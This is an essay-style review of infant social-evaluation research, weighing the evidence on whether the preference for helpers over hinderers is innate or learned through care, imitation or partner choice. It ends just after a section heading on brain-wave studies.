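Parents don't seem to need to deliberately teach their children to help. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) reviewed observations of families and concluded that young children help without instruction or reward from their parents, though they note that such studies can't establish causes. The review offers little evidence about whether children learn from being helped.

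By 21 months, children also adjust their helping to how a particular person has treated them. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's the Thought That Counts* describes experiments in which actresses offered a child a toy and the child later had a chance to hand a toy to one of them. Children favoured an actress who had tried and failed to give them the toy over one who had been unwilling. When one actress had succeeded and the other had tried but failed, children helped both equally. The children had learned which actresses were willing to give them things, but nothing in the experiment taught them that willingness matters more than success.

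### Siblings, and the people parents like

The case that experience creates an expectation, at least in part, looks strongest for fairness. Hamlin and Tan cite a 2017 study by Talee Ziv and Jessica Sommerville in which infants looked longer at unequal than at equal distributions at 12 months, but not at six or nine. Hamlin and Tan suggest that infants may come to expect equal distributions as they see more things shared equally at home.

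Ziv and Sommerville also found that, among the older infants, the strength of this response was related to whether they had siblings. Infants with siblings see a lot of sharing and complaints about it, so we would expect this relation if infants learn about fairness from daily life. Around the age when the expectation first appears, infants who had begun to share were more likely to have it, and differences in language or motor skills did not explain this link.

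This evidence doesn't show that infants need such experience to develop the expectation. First-born infants develop it too, so having siblings can at most adjust it. Families with several children also differ from families with one in many other ways. It is also unclear when the expectation first appears, since Hamlin and Tan cite another study in which ten-month-olds expected two animated characters to receive equal shares.

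Parents can also unintentionally teach infants whom to deal with. In 2022 Ashley Thomas, Rebecca Saxe and Elizabeth Spelke showed 12-month-olds edited videos in which their own parent was friendly with one of two unfamiliar puppets. The infants then expected that puppet to engage with them. Infants who saw another infant's parent in the video did not expect this. Infants also expected a puppet that had engaged with them to respond to their parent.

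A parent's friends are a sensible guide to who is likely to be friendly, but infants can't be born knowing who those friends are. Nor can they be born knowing who cares about whom, which infants in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* worked out by watching who helped. In both studies, infants learned facts about particular people from experience. They still needed some way of getting from "she is friendly to my mother" to "she will be friendly to me", and the researchers did not test whether that inference was innate or learned.

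### Infants in other cultures

Comparing infants from societies that care for them differently might show whether care matters. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions when Inferring Others' Social Preferences* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2015) tested 12-month-olds in South Korea with an animated hill scene. The infants looked for 26.7 seconds when the climber approached the hinderer and 11.0 seconds when it approached the helper, the same pattern as in American ten-month-olds. Each figure comes from only eight infants.

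When the helper tried but failed to push the climber up, 12-month-olds showed no reliable difference in looking time, but 16-month-olds again looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer. Infants may therefore get better at reading a helper's intentions between these ages, through experience or maturation.

Agreement between Korean and American infants is weak evidence for innateness, because parents in both countries comfort babies and hand them things they can't reach. It would be more informative to compare places where infants differ in how often, or by whom, they are helped. *Early empathy development* compares how infants in Uganda and the United Kingdom react, at 9 and 18 months, when their mother or an experimenter pretends to be hurt. Researchers could use the same design to study responses to helpers and hinderers, but they would also need to measure how people in each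 place treat infants, because nationality is a poor indicator of the care an infant receives.

### How to show that care creates the preference

A study of this kind would need a record of how often people help each infant, and none of the attachment studies has one. Biro and colleagues, for example, rated mothers' sensitivity from 15 minutes in a laboratory. Researchers would have to film infants at home on many ordinary days, starting in their first weeks, and count how often people help or hinder them and how often they see people help or hinder others.

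Next, researchers would coach a randomly chosen half of the parents to notice what their infant is trying to do and help with it. Every month or two, all the infants would watch the ball scene and take a separate test of whether they understood what the protagonist wanted. That test matters because extra help might teach infants about goals, as the sticky mittens seem to, without teaching them whom to like.

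If care only adjusts the preference, infants should favour the helper as soon as they understand the scene, and care should change only how strong that preference is. If care creates the preference, infants should go through a period when they understand the scene but favour neither character, and that period should be shorter for infants who get more help. A nativist could still explain this second result, because being helped might trigger an innate preference, as hearing peeps prepares ducklings to respond to the mallard call.

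To rule that out, researchers could test whether infants learn to value an act that evolution could not have prepared them for. Some parents would tap their infant twice on the shoulder whenever they were about to help, and stroke the infant's elbow at neutral moments. Other parents would do the reverse. After some weeks, the infants would watch one puppet tap a second puppet's shoulder and a third puppet stroke the second's elbow, with no help following either gesture. If each group preferred the puppet that used the gesture their parents had paired with help, the infants would have learned from their own care to favor a stranger for how it treats another. Infants could then, in principle, learn to like helpers in the same way, though researchers would still need evidence from the home recordings that ordinary care provides enough of the right experience.

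## Do infants see helping, or only one agent copying another?

Unlike the learning accounts, one rival of the moral core holds that infants know a good deal about people from birth. Spelke thinks they have one core system for agents and another for social beings, but in her book *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that infants younger than about ten months have no concept of helping. If she is right, a six-month-old who reaches for the helper must like something else about it. One possibility is that the helper moves as the climber moves, and infants like characters who copy others.

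### Two systems that don't combine

Spelke and Hamlin use the term "social goal" for a goal that concerns another individual, such as helping it. According to Spelke, neither the core agent system nor the core social system can represent such a goal. The agent system represents what someone is trying to do to an object or where they are trying to go. The social system represents that two individuals are engaged with each other, sharing attention or a mood, but not what either is trying to achieve. A young infant can therefore see a movement as an action with a goal or as a social gesture, but not as both at once. Spelke suspects that the two systems compete for the infant's attention.

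Her evidence comes mostly from what younger infants fail to do. In one experiment, infants watched two people standing side by side turn to face each other and talk, then swap places. Ten-month-olds expected each person to turn the other way to face their partner again, but younger infants were no more surprised when someone turned away from the person they were answering than when they turned toward them. Nine-month-olds smile at people who imitate their gestures but not at people who imitate what they do with objects. Ten-month-olds take objects more readily from someone whose speech or singing sounds familiar, while younger infants take them from anyone.

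Each of these failures has other possible causes. An infant may have trouble working out which way is left after two people swap places, and an infant who takes a toy from anyone may just want the toy.

Spelke thinks language helps infants combine the two systems towards the end of the first year. But by her own account, infants don't confidently know the meanings of common words until about 14 months. If they understand social goals at ten months, they do so with very little language.

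### Copying in the helping scenes

Helpers tend to move like the character they help. Woo and Spelke point out that the helper in the hill scene goes up with the climber, while the hinderer comes down against it. In the box scene, the protagonist and the helper both lift the lid, and the hinderer pushes it shut. The resemblance is harder to see in the ball scene. The ball rolls sideways when the protagonist drops it, and the helper passes it back sideways, but the hinderer also moves off with it.

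The usual control conditions don't show whether infants see helping or copying. Woo and colleagues report that infants had no preference between a puppet that gave a ball to a mechanical claw and one that took a ball from it. The moral core hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the hypothesis that infants like imitators, if infants don't see a claw as someone to imitate.

Infants notice imitation by four months of age. In experiments Spelke describes, they watched two people, or two animated characters, respond to a third. One copied the third and the other did something different. When the two responders later appeared by themselves, infants looked longer at the imitator. Researchers have used the same measure to show that three-month-olds prefer helpers to hinderers.

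Powell and Spelke (2018), in *Human infants' understanding of social imitation*, tested what infants expect an imitator to do next. They ran ten conditions with infants aged 4 to 5.5 months and one experiment with 12-month-olds. In the basic version, infants saw five animated shapes with faces, a pair on each side and one in the middle. The members of a pair each moved and made a sound, and then the middle shape responded. It always responded in the same way, which matched only one pair. In the test, it approached each pair in turn and moved in time with them.

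The infants expected the middle shape to approach the pair it had imitated. But when the imitated shapes did the approaching, infants showed no sign of expecting them to favour their imitator. If infants had noticed only that some shapes were alike, they should have expected approaches in both directions. Powell and Spelke conclude that infants take imitation to reveal something about the imitator's attitude.

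Infants usually look longer at events they don't expect, but Powell and Spelke argue that when a scene is hard to follow, infants may look longer at events they *do* expect. They therefore began by testing for a difference in either direction, with a suitably strict statistical threshold. This procedure is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute because longer looking at either event can count as evidence of the same expectation.

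The one-way expectation does fit a detail of the hill results. If the helper is an imitator, the climber is its model, and young infants should not expect the climber to approach the helper. Woo and colleagues report that ten-month-olds look longer when the climber approaches the hinderer, but younger infants do not. A defender of the moral core can answer that predicting whom someone else will like is harder than liking someone oneself.

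Infants might also learn to like imitators. Powell and Spelke note that parents imitate babies' sounds and facial expressions, so by four months an infant has often seen a friendly person copy it. They also cite a view, which Heyes shares, that infants' earliest imitation reflects learned associations between seeing and doing, and gains its social meaning from experience. Even if Spelke is right about what attracts infants to the helper, they may have learned to find it attractive.

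Imitation and helping may not be competing explanations, since in Powell's later account both are signs that one individual has adopted another's goals.

### Helpers and characters who move alone

Hamlin replied to the book in *Core morality?* (2023), arguing that young infants have a robust understanding of social goals and intentions. Some of her evidence comes from the original hill study, where the neutral character went up the hill just as the helper did, but independently of the climber. Infants still preferred the helper. In 2018, Chae and Song gave infants the same kind of choice and got the same result. If infants liked whoever moved like the climber, they should have liked the helper and the neutral character about equally.

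But on Spelke's view, imitation matters because it shows that one individual is engaged with another, not just because the two act alike. A character that goes up the hill by itself shows no interest in the climber, so an infant who understood engagement but not helping could still prefer the helper.

Infants' preference for the neutral character over the hinderer is harder for Spelke to explain, because the hinderer at least interacted with the climber. She would need the extra assumption, which is plausible, that infants dislike someone who moves against another character more than someone who ignores that character.

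Hamlin's experiment with the climber's eyes distinguishes better between the two explanations. The upward pusher moved with the climber whichever way the eyes pointed, but infants reliably preferred it only when the climber looked uphill.

### Trying and failing

If infants understand helping, they should care what a character is trying to do, even when it fails. In 2013 Hamlin gave eight-month-olds a choice between a character that had tried and failed to help a protagonist and one that had tried and failed to hinder it. They preferred the would-be helper, even though the protagonist got what it wanted only when the hinderer failed.

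This counts against the idea that infants like whoever appears alongside a happy ending, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that they like whoever copies the protagonist. Someone who tries to help lift a lid has to pull it upwards, as the protagonist does, whether or not it opens. The would-be helper may therefore also have copied the protagonist more closely.

Hamlin also cites experiments on sharing by Geraci, Surian and a colleague. Infants of four and nine months preferred a character that tried and failed to divide things equally between two recipients over one that tried and failed to divide them unequally. Nobody received anything, so the infants could not have judged by the result. A preference for copying doesn't obviously explain this either, but an infant could favour equal treatment without understanding what it means to help someone reach a goal.

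### A helper who copies less

The best tests of the copying explanation come from Spelke's own laboratory. In Woo and Spelke's experiment with the bear and the swapped toys, 21 of 24 fifteen-month-olds chose the rabbit that opened the box now holding the bear's toy. Copying can't easily explain their choice, because the bear had never tried to open that box.

The eight-month-olds' choice is harder to interpret. Twenty of 24 preferred the rabbit that opened the bear's original box, but this rabbit had also done what the bear had been trying to do, so the infants may have preferred it because it copied the bear.

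Woo and Spelke therefore changed the scene. The boxes now started open, and the bear jumped in and grasped the toy without touching a lid. To check that eight-month-olds understood this simpler action, they had a hand take the toy out of the box, then showed the bear going either to the toy or into the empty box. The 24 infants looked for 9.9 seconds when the bear entered the empty box and 7.5 seconds when it went to the toy, which suggests they had seen the toy as its goal.

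In the next experiment, two rabbits watched the bear take its toy several times. The toys then changed places, and each rabbit opened one box. The helpful rabbit opened a box the bear had never entered, while the unhelpful rabbit opened the bear's usual box. Neither copied the bear exactly, and although the unhelpful rabbit came closer, infants preferred the helpful one.

### Helpers with false beliefs

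Hamlin and Ullman's elephant experiment did not show how infants would respond to a helper who was mistaken about where things were. Woo and Spelke (2022) tested this with the bear and rabbits in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Social Evaluations of Agents Who Act on False Beliefs*. In one condition, the rabbits watched a pair of hands swap the toys and close the boxes, and in the other they were away during the swap.

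When the rabbits did not see the swap, the one that opens the bear's usual box presumably thinks it is giving the bear its toy. The other rabbit reveals the toy only by accident. Infants should prefer the first rabbit if they judge by intentions and the second if they judge by results.

The infants took part over Zoom. After the show, the two rabbits appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a friendly voice asked, "Who do you like?" In the second experiment, each rabbit started behind the bear, which made it clearer that the rabbit was choosing between the boxes.

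| Experiment | Did the rabbits see the swap? | Infants | Rabbit that infants looked at more | Its share of their looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 24 | Opened the box with the bear's toy | 55.0% |
| 1 | No | 24 | Opened the bear's usual box | 57.4% |
| 2 | Yes | 27 | Opened the box with the bear's toy | 56.2% |
| 2 | No | 26 | Opened the bear's usual box | 56.7% |

The preferences are small, but the researchers registered both experiments in advance, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as any one of these in fewer than one in 60 experiments. Copying can't explain why the preference reversed, because each rabbit did the same thing in both conditions, which differed only in whether the rabbit was present during the swap. Confusion can't easily explain the reversal either, since confused infants should have had no preference.

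Several of the secondary statistics for the second experiment repeat those for the first, apparently by mistake, though the main tests are consistent with the averages. The history of research on false beliefs is a bigger reason for caution. Children usually fail spoken tests of false belief until about age four. Some experiments that measured looking or behaviour instead seemed to show that toddlers understand such beliefs, but several independent groups and one of the original groups have failed to reproduce those findings.

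Woo and Spelke suggest that infants may pay more attention to beliefs when someone else stands to gain or lose, or that liking a character is easier than predicting what it will do. They had found a similar sensitivity in 15-month-olds in three experiments, reported in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022). Still, it would be surprising if eight-month-olds could do something that toddlers do so unreliably, and another laboratory should repeat the experiment. The infants may have used a simpler method, such as remembering where the toy was when the rabbits were last on stage. That takes less understanding than a concept of false belief, but more than noticing who copies whom.

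### Spelke's answer

Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, accepts that in some studies young infants favour helpers who do not imitate. She argues that it is still unclear why they do, and offers two explanations that don't require infants to understand social goals.

One rival explanation is that infants see the helper as a better agent rather than a better companion. They have watched the protagonist fail repeatedly, and the helper is able and willing to advance the task. This fits the hill experiment well, since the climber is stuck until the helper arrives, but it fits poorly with the false-belief experiments, in which infants preferred the rabbit that opened the wrong box.

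The other explanation is that infants find helpers interesting because helpers sometimes act on objects and sometimes engage with other characters. But in the experiments with the bear, both rabbits opened boxes in front of the bear, so it is hard to see why infants would find one more interesting than the other.

Spelke also cites evidence that moral evaluation is learned. In many experiments it develops gradually, and infants often dislike hinderers before they like helpers. This is weak evidence, since innate abilities can also mature gradually.

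Spelke's other argument is that core knowledge builds on perception, so infants can't readily use it to tell apart actions that differ only in intention. For example, a character might push a climber uphill to help it or to get it out of the way. Only the push meant to help deserves praise, but the two can look identical.

If eight-month-olds can distinguish a well-meaning rabbit from one that helps by accident, Spelke could say that they have learned to do so. She already allows that infants may learn how particular people's actions predict their social behaviour, and that this learning may affect whom they like before they have a concept of helping. But if infants understood the rabbits' social goals at eight months, the core systems would have to start working together earlier than she proposed, and language would be an even less likely cause of that.

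### How strong is the evidence before ten months?

Experiments with toddlers can't decide this dispute, because Spelke agrees that older infants understand social goals. The relevant studies are those that include infants under ten months.

| What infants compared | Age | Could copying or engagement explain the preference? | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper and character moving alone | 6 and 10 months | Yes, if infants value engagement | Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom; Chae and Song |
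| Upward and downward pusher, with the climber's eyes uphill or loose | 6 to 11 months | Not easily | Hamlin |
| Failed helper and failed hinderer | 8 months | Yes | Hamlin |
| Rabbits opening different boxes after the bear grasped a toy directly | 8 months | Not easily | Woo and Spelke |
| Rabbits that had or had not seen the swap | 8 months | Not easily | Woo and Spelke |

The three studies that copying can't easily explain all come from the laboratories of the two people in the dispute. Those laboratories are not entirely separate, because Woo had worked with Hamlin before running the experiments with the bear. But Spelke co-wrote two papers whose results count against her own explanation, so wishful thinking is unlikely to have produced those results.

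Failed replications weaken the hill studies most. After 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper, relying on finer comparisons that assume this preference would be risky. The null result is an equal problem for Spelke's explanation. The helper on the hill also moves as the climber does, so infants who like imitators should have chosen it too.

The bear experiments with eight-month-olds partly avoid this problem, because they used a different scene and the later ones measured looking rather than reaching. They are the best evidence that infants under ten months understand helping, but no independent laboratory has repeated them, so the evidence is still thin. Almost no comparable evidence exists for infants of six months or younger.

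A simple scene could test copying against helping more directly. A puppet pulls at a heavy door but can't open it. One character goes to the other side and pushes, and the door opens. Another stands beside the puppet and pulls at the air. Infants should prefer the character that pulls if they like imitators, and the one that pushes if they understand helping. They might also prefer the pusher because it got the door open, so the researchers would need a version in which the push fails.

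### Social knowledge without morality

If Spelke is right, infants start life with knowledge of people but no morality, and have to learn what helping is and why it is good. Hamlin accepts that if young infants can't represent social goals, they can't have the kind of moral core she proposes, because most moral concepts involve what one individual intends to do to another.

Showing that Spelke is wrong about social goals would not establish a moral core. An infant might recognise helping without liking helpers, or learn to recognise it well before ten months. In her response, Spelke revises her definition of innateness so that a cognitive system is innate if it already works during the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to. By eight months, people have helped an infant thousands of times, so experiments at that age can show that infants understand helping, but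 not that they understood it from the start.

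## Choosing a good partner: the evolutionary argument and infants' self-interest

Even if eight-month-olds understand helping, they may have learned to value it. Nativists also have an argument from evolution, which does not depend on testing ever younger infants. People who can choose their partners do better if they choose well, so natural selection should have given us an ability to tell good partners from bad ones. An infant who reaches for the helper may be using that ability.

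### Why selection would favour judging others

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, set out the evolutionary part of this argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People often gain more by cooperating than by working alone.
2. Some partners are more reliable than others, and their past behaviour is a guide to what they will do next.
3. People can choose their partners and leave bad ones.
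4. People who judge partners well therefore do better, so selection favours the ability to judge them.
5. Because others are judging them too, people also do better if they are worth choosing.

In this theory, individuals can leave a partner who cheats, whereas in older theories two individuals are stuck with each other and each answers cheating with cheating. Baumard and colleagues give the example of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. A cheated client swims off to another cleaner. Clients also watch how cleaners treat other fish, much as infants in the hill task watch how one character treats another, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is nearby.

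People leave bad partners too. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, one party to a dispute often moves to another camp. People are also fairly good at judging one another. In one experiment, 122 secondary-school students guessed how generous their classmates had been in an anonymous money-sharing game, and did better than chance. They were most accurate about their friends and about classmates they disliked, which suggests that much of this skill depends on knowing the person.

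According to Baumard and colleagues, the freedom to leave also explains why people care about fairness. Suppose one partner puts three units of work into a joint project and another puts in one. The first should get three times as much, because otherwise that partner would do better to take the smaller role in three projects.

The last step is meant to explain why people have moral feelings at all. Baumard and colleagues imagine two partners with equally good records. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so benefits him, while Ann values doing so for its own sake. Ann is the better choice, since Bob will cheat once he is sure of getting away with it. People are good at reading motives, and one mistake can ruin a reputation, so the most efficient way to seem like Ann may be to share her motives. Moral concern can therefore be genuine even if it evolved because it attracted partners.

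Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, finds support for this approach in studies of children and other primates, but thinks it leaves out a distinctively human tendency to set aside who has earned what and help someone in need.

### The step to infants

The theory is mainly about adults' sense of fairness, but Hamlin applies partner choice to infants. She takes their preference for helpers as evidence that the ability to evaluate others evolved along with cooperation and does not come only from socialisation.

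However, selection could have favoured good learners instead. A child who learns to spot cheats before having to choose partners will do as well as one born with the skill.

An unlearned preference has an advantage if mistakes are harmful before there has been time to learn. That is hard to argue for infants, who can't choose their caregivers or leave them for others. By the time children pick their own playmates, they have had two or three years of being helped and hindered. Partner choice therefore gives us reason to expect fairly good judgment at that age, but not at six months.

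An ability can develop before it is useful, as milk teeth start to form before birth. If social evaluation develops this way, the evolutionary argument adds little to the case that it appears early, and that case has to rest on the experiments with infants.

### Infants with many carers

A better nativist reply is that human infants depend on many people. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that other apes are cared for almost entirely by their mothers. In humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of the care after early infancy, on average across many present-day cultures. Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, argue that this shared care favoured youngsters who were keen to appeal to other people and good at monitoring their intentions. A baby can't decide who picks it up, but it can smile at one person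 and scream at another, which may affect who comes back.

I think this is a good reason to expect infants to be interested in people's intentions, but a weaker reason to expect them to prefer the helper on the hill. An infant mostly needs to know who will look after it, and the best evidence is usually how each person has treated it so far. Seeing someone help a third party is useful mainly when the infant doesn't yet know the helper. The figure of one half also applies only after early infancy, so the reply is weakest for the youngest infants, whose preferences would be the best evidence of innateness.

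Hrdy and Burkart also give learning a large role. Carers rewarded infants who engaged them, and those rewards shaped how the infants behaved and what sounds they made. On this account, infants may have evolved to want to please people but still have to learn how.

### Useful partners and good ones

If infants evaluate others in order to choose partners, they should want partners who will be useful to them, whether or not those partners are good. In Baumard and colleagues' theory, the pressure to be like Ann falls on people who hope to be chosen. Those choosing, including an infant watching the hill, only need someone who will treat *them* well. The infant would do well to like someone who is kind to its friends and nasty to its enemies, and to overlook a bad record if the offer is good enough. An infant that disliked hindering as such would not make these exceptions.

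Hamlin, Neha Mahajan and colleagues tested the first exception in *Not Like Me = Bad* (2013). Infants chose between graham crackers and green beans, then watched two rabbit puppets taste both foods. One rabbit liked the food the infant had chosen, and the other liked the food the infant had turned down. The infant then saw one of these rabbits drop its ball. One dog puppet gave the ball back, and another ran off with it.

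| Age | Taste of the rabbit that dropped the ball | Infants who chose the dog that gave it back |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Same as the infant's | 12 of 16 |
| 9 months | Opposite | 3 of 16 |
| 14 months | Same as the infant's | 8 of 8 |
| 14 months | Opposite | 0 of 8 |

At both ages, a difference this large between the two conditions would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 experiments.

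A second experiment added a neutral puppet that had neither helped nor harmed anyone. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, 15 of 16 fourteen-month-olds preferred the dog that took the rabbit's ball to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the dog that helped the rabbit. They seem to have liked the dog that took the ball and disliked the one that helped. Nine-month-olds had no reliable preferences in this experiment.

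Infants may have felt that the rabbit deserved bad treatment, or enjoyed seeing it suffer, or liked the thief for sharing their dislike. Hamlin leans towards the last explanation, that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She argues that this rule would be more useful than a sense of deserved punishment, because it also applies to outsiders and to friends of enemies.

The same rule could explain why eight-month-olds prefer a character who harms a wrongdoer to one who helps it. In Hamlin's later study, infants averaging four and a half months showed the same preference once they had watched the wrongdoing many times. Infants may approve of punishment, or they may dislike the wrongdoer and so like anyone who treats it badly. Older infants who saw the *victim* of a bad act drop a ball preferred the character who gave it back. This result shows that they don't just match bad with bad, but it fits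 both explanations.

The food-taste results come from small groups of infants, tested in laboratories that have reported unusually strong preferences before. In a later test of 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months, most did not first choose the puppet that shared their taste. If infants don't dislike a rabbit puppet for its taste in food, they have no reason to like puppets that harm it.

*I pick you* (2014) reports a similar bias with real people. White 15-month-olds chose between an adult who had shared toys equally and one who had not. They chose the fair adult 59 percent of the time when the unfair one had favoured an Asian recipient, but 42 percent when the unfair one had favoured a white recipient. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 18 experiments.

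### What a wrongdoer's offer is worth

Arber Tasimi and Karen Wynn tested the other exception, that infants should overlook bad behaviour if the offer is good enough. Tasimi called the experiment "the deal with the devil" (Medical Xpress, 2016). Children and babies almost always take the larger of two offers if they know nothing about who is making them. Tasimi and Wynn asked whether they would still take it from a wrongdoer.

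Infants aged 12 and 13 months saw one puppet help and another hinder. When the helper then offered one cracker and the hinderer offered two, infants tended to take the single cracker. When the hinderer offered eight to the helper's one, they overcame their reluctance to deal with it. Five- and eight-year-olds were also much more willing to deal with a mean character when it offered substantially more than a nice one.

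These results fit the idea that infants weigh a partner's character against what the partner offers. But they don't show that the infants' dislike was merely self-interested. Adults who disapprove of a company may still buy from it if its prices are low enough, and that doesn't make their disapproval any less moral. Giving up a cracker doesn't show that the dislike was moral, either. A puppet that has just treated someone badly might snatch the cracker back, so the smaller offer may have seemed safer.

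Older children also sometimes prefer the useful partner. In *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*, researchers expected eight- and nine-year-olds to favour partners who had turned down an unfairly large share, even though refusing it wastes what was on offer. The children avoided those partners instead.

### What would make an evaluation moral

Baumard and colleagues suggest impartiality as one criterion for whether an evaluation is moral. They distinguish fairness from friendship and love of family, in which people do more for those they are closer to. To the extent that morality requires impartiality, they say, these attachments are not in themselves moral. By this criterion, an infant's evaluation is moral if the infant dislikes hindering no matter who the victim is, so the evaluations of the infants who preferred the thief would not qualify.

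That may be too strict. Adults also take pleasure in an enemy's bad luck, but many would still admit that robbing the enemy was wrong. A fairer test is whether infants still hold mistreatment against the wrongdoer when they dislike the victim. In *Not Like Me = Bad*, 14-month-olds apparently did not, since they preferred the thief even to a puppet that had done no harm.

Another sign would be a preference for helpers who cannot be of use to the infant. Infants might see one character help a stranger and then leave for good, while another hinders the stranger and stays with a supply of toys. If the infants still looked longer at pictures of the helper, its usefulness to them would not easily explain why. Warneken's point suggests a further version, in which the character helps someone too weak ever to return the favour.

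A moral evaluation should also respond to wrongdoing in particular, not just to unusual behaviour. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* proposes testing whether infants also dislike people who break rules unrelated to morality. If infants avoid someone who wears a hat on one foot as much as they avoid someone who shares unfairly, they may just dislike odd behaviour.

Self-interest could also explain infants' attention to intentions, which Hamlin treats as a sign that they evaluate others much as adults do when making moral judgments. A completely selfish person choosing a partner needs to know whether a kindness was deliberate, because an accidental one is less likely to happen again. The experiments in which helpers differed in what they knew or believed therefore can't show whether infants' preferences are moral.

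### Do infants expect a helper to help others?

Whether infants want useful partners or good ones, partner choice depends on the assumption that the helper's treatment of the climber reflects a general disposition to help, not a relationship with that particular climber. Otherwise, it would not indicate how the helper would treat the infant.

In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Bill Pepe, Brandon Woo, Ashley Thomas and Lindsey Powell tested which inference infants make. They ran four preregistered experiments over Zoom, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months. All the characters were animated shapes with eyes.

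Experiment 1 began with a version of the hill scene, in which a yellow ball struggled to push a boulder uphill. Infants saw one character help the ball three times and another push it back down three times. In a new scene, the ball wanted to reach a platform, but a wall stood in the way. Sometimes the past helper moved the wall aside, and sometimes the past hinderer did. Experiment 2 was the same except that the wall blocked a lavender cone that infants had not seen before. Experiment 3 used new characters, and the past helper had to choose between moving a wall for the character it had helped and moving one for a newcomer.

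| Experiment | Event that might surprise infants | Looking at it | Alternative | Looking at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past hinderer helps the same recipient | 20.9 s | Past helper does so | 17.2 s |
| 2 | Past hinderer helps a new recipient | 19.4 s | Past helper does so | 19.6 s |
| 3 | Helper chooses a new recipient over its old one | 18.0 s | Helper chooses its old one | 18.3 s |
| 4 | Helper chooses the recipient it had passed over before | 8.7 s | Helper chooses the one it had favoured | 7.4 s |

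In Experiment 1, infants expected the helper, not the hinderer, to keep helping the ball. Copying can't explain this, because whoever moved the wall travelled at right angles to the ball's path. In Experiment 2, infants had no such expectation about the newcomer. A difference this large between the two experiments would arise by chance about one time in 35.

The null result in Experiment 3 is harder to interpret. If infants thought the helper was attached to its old recipient, they might have expected it to choose that recipient again. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants allowed for the possibility that the helper cared even more about the newcomer. The researchers had recognised this possibility in advance, but it means Experiment 3 could not count strongly against their account.

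Experiment 4 tested this idea. A helper stood on a plateau above three alleys, and each character in an alley had a ball out of reach. Infants saw three kinds of event, three times each. The helper fetched the ball for character A when A was alone, chose B over A when both needed help, and chose C over B when both needed help. In the test, A and C needed help together for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A, and a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 55 experiments.

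Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants had ranked the characters by how much the helper cared about each one. They point out that the helper had helped A and C equally often. But A got help in only three of its six events, whereas C got help in all three of its events. An infant could therefore expect C to get the ball by remembering how often each character was passed over, without working out that C ranks above B and B above A. A longer chain would avoid this problem, because researchers could then test two characters from the middle with equal records. Under either explanation, the infants' expectations were about particular recipients, not about how helpful the helper was in general.

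### Why this is a problem for partner choice

If the results are right, an infant who sees one stranger help another learns mainly that those two get on. Partner choice then gives the infant no reason to reach for the helper. This might explain some of the failed replications. Schlingloff and colleagues' 15-month-olds split evenly between helper and hinderer, although Pepe and colleagues' results suggest that infants of that age understand helping. Schlingloff's infants may have understood the scene but had no reason to care which stranger was the climber's friend.

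A defender can answer that helping the same recipient three times is poor evidence of a general disposition. An adult, too, might conclude that the two were friends, and Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants might infer a disposition if they saw someone help several different characters. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support the usual interpretation of the hill task, because the helper there also helps only one climber.

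The null result in Experiment 2 may also understate what infants expect. The recipient and the goal changed at the same time, which may have been too much for infants to follow. The experiment could easily have missed an expectation half as strong as the one in Experiment 1. Experiment 4 shows that infants can keep track of a helper while the recipients change, but there the goal stayed the same.

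The best evidence for the defender comes from studies that combine helping with fairness, where a past helper or hinderer hands things out to new recipients. Surian, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?*, found that 14-month-olds expected a past helper to share equally but didn't expect this of a past hinderer. Pepe and colleagues object that infants usually expect anyone to share equally. The infants dropped that expectation for the hinderer, but they didn't expect the hinderer to be unfair. Infants might also think that someone who hands things out is a leader or carer, and doubt that a hinderer would have that role.

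This objection works less well against *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* (2023), in which Gill and Sommerville also ran the test in reverse. After infants saw someone share unfairly, they looked longer when that person helped than when that person hindered, as if they had expected hindering. After they saw someone share fairly, they looked equally long at both. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026), Zeng, Gill and Sommerville used a scene with an aggressor, a victim and either a protector or a bystander. Infants expected protectors and victims to share fairly, but had no significant expectation about bystanders. They expected aggressors to share unfairly in an experiment with 160 infants, but not when the researchers repeated it with 96.

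These studies suggest that infants sometimes infer a disposition, perhaps more readily from bad behaviour than from good. That would be enough for a cautious chooser, who mainly needs to know whom to avoid. Pepe and colleagues did not test whether infants would be surprised if a past helper hindered a newcomer, so their results leave this possibility open. However, the infants in the fairness studies were mostly in their second year, and some were over two. In exploratory analyses, Zeng and colleagues found that infants' inferences were related to their social contact, as one might expect if they learn from other people what a protector or an aggressor is like.

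A defender could instead drop the assumption that infants look for general kindness. Pepe and colleagues mention that infants may value someone who has been loyal to a partner. But loyalty to someone else is useful to an infant only if the infant can become a partner too. In Experiment 3, infants did not expect the helper to stay loyal when a newcomer also needed help.

Infants with many carers might have more use for knowledge of relationships, since it matters to a baby which people care about its mother. Evolution could well have favoured an ability to notice this. But that ability would lead infants to like people who help their own family, and would give them no reason to prefer a wooden shape that helps another. It would also be an ability to follow friendship and family ties, which Baumard and colleagues distinguish from the impartial concern they set out to explain.

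## Brain waves, gaze and pupils during helping and hindering

An infant's reach shows which character it chose but not why. *Precursors to morality in development as a complex interplay*, a 2015 paper by Jason Cowell and Jean Decety, notes that researchers switch between rich and lean interpretations of the same preference. A rich interpretation is that the infant evaluated what someone did, while a lean one is that it noticed a bounce or an upward movement. Several teams have therefore recorded infants' brain activity, eye movements and pupils while they watch the characters, to find out what kind of process is involved.

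### From electrodes to averages

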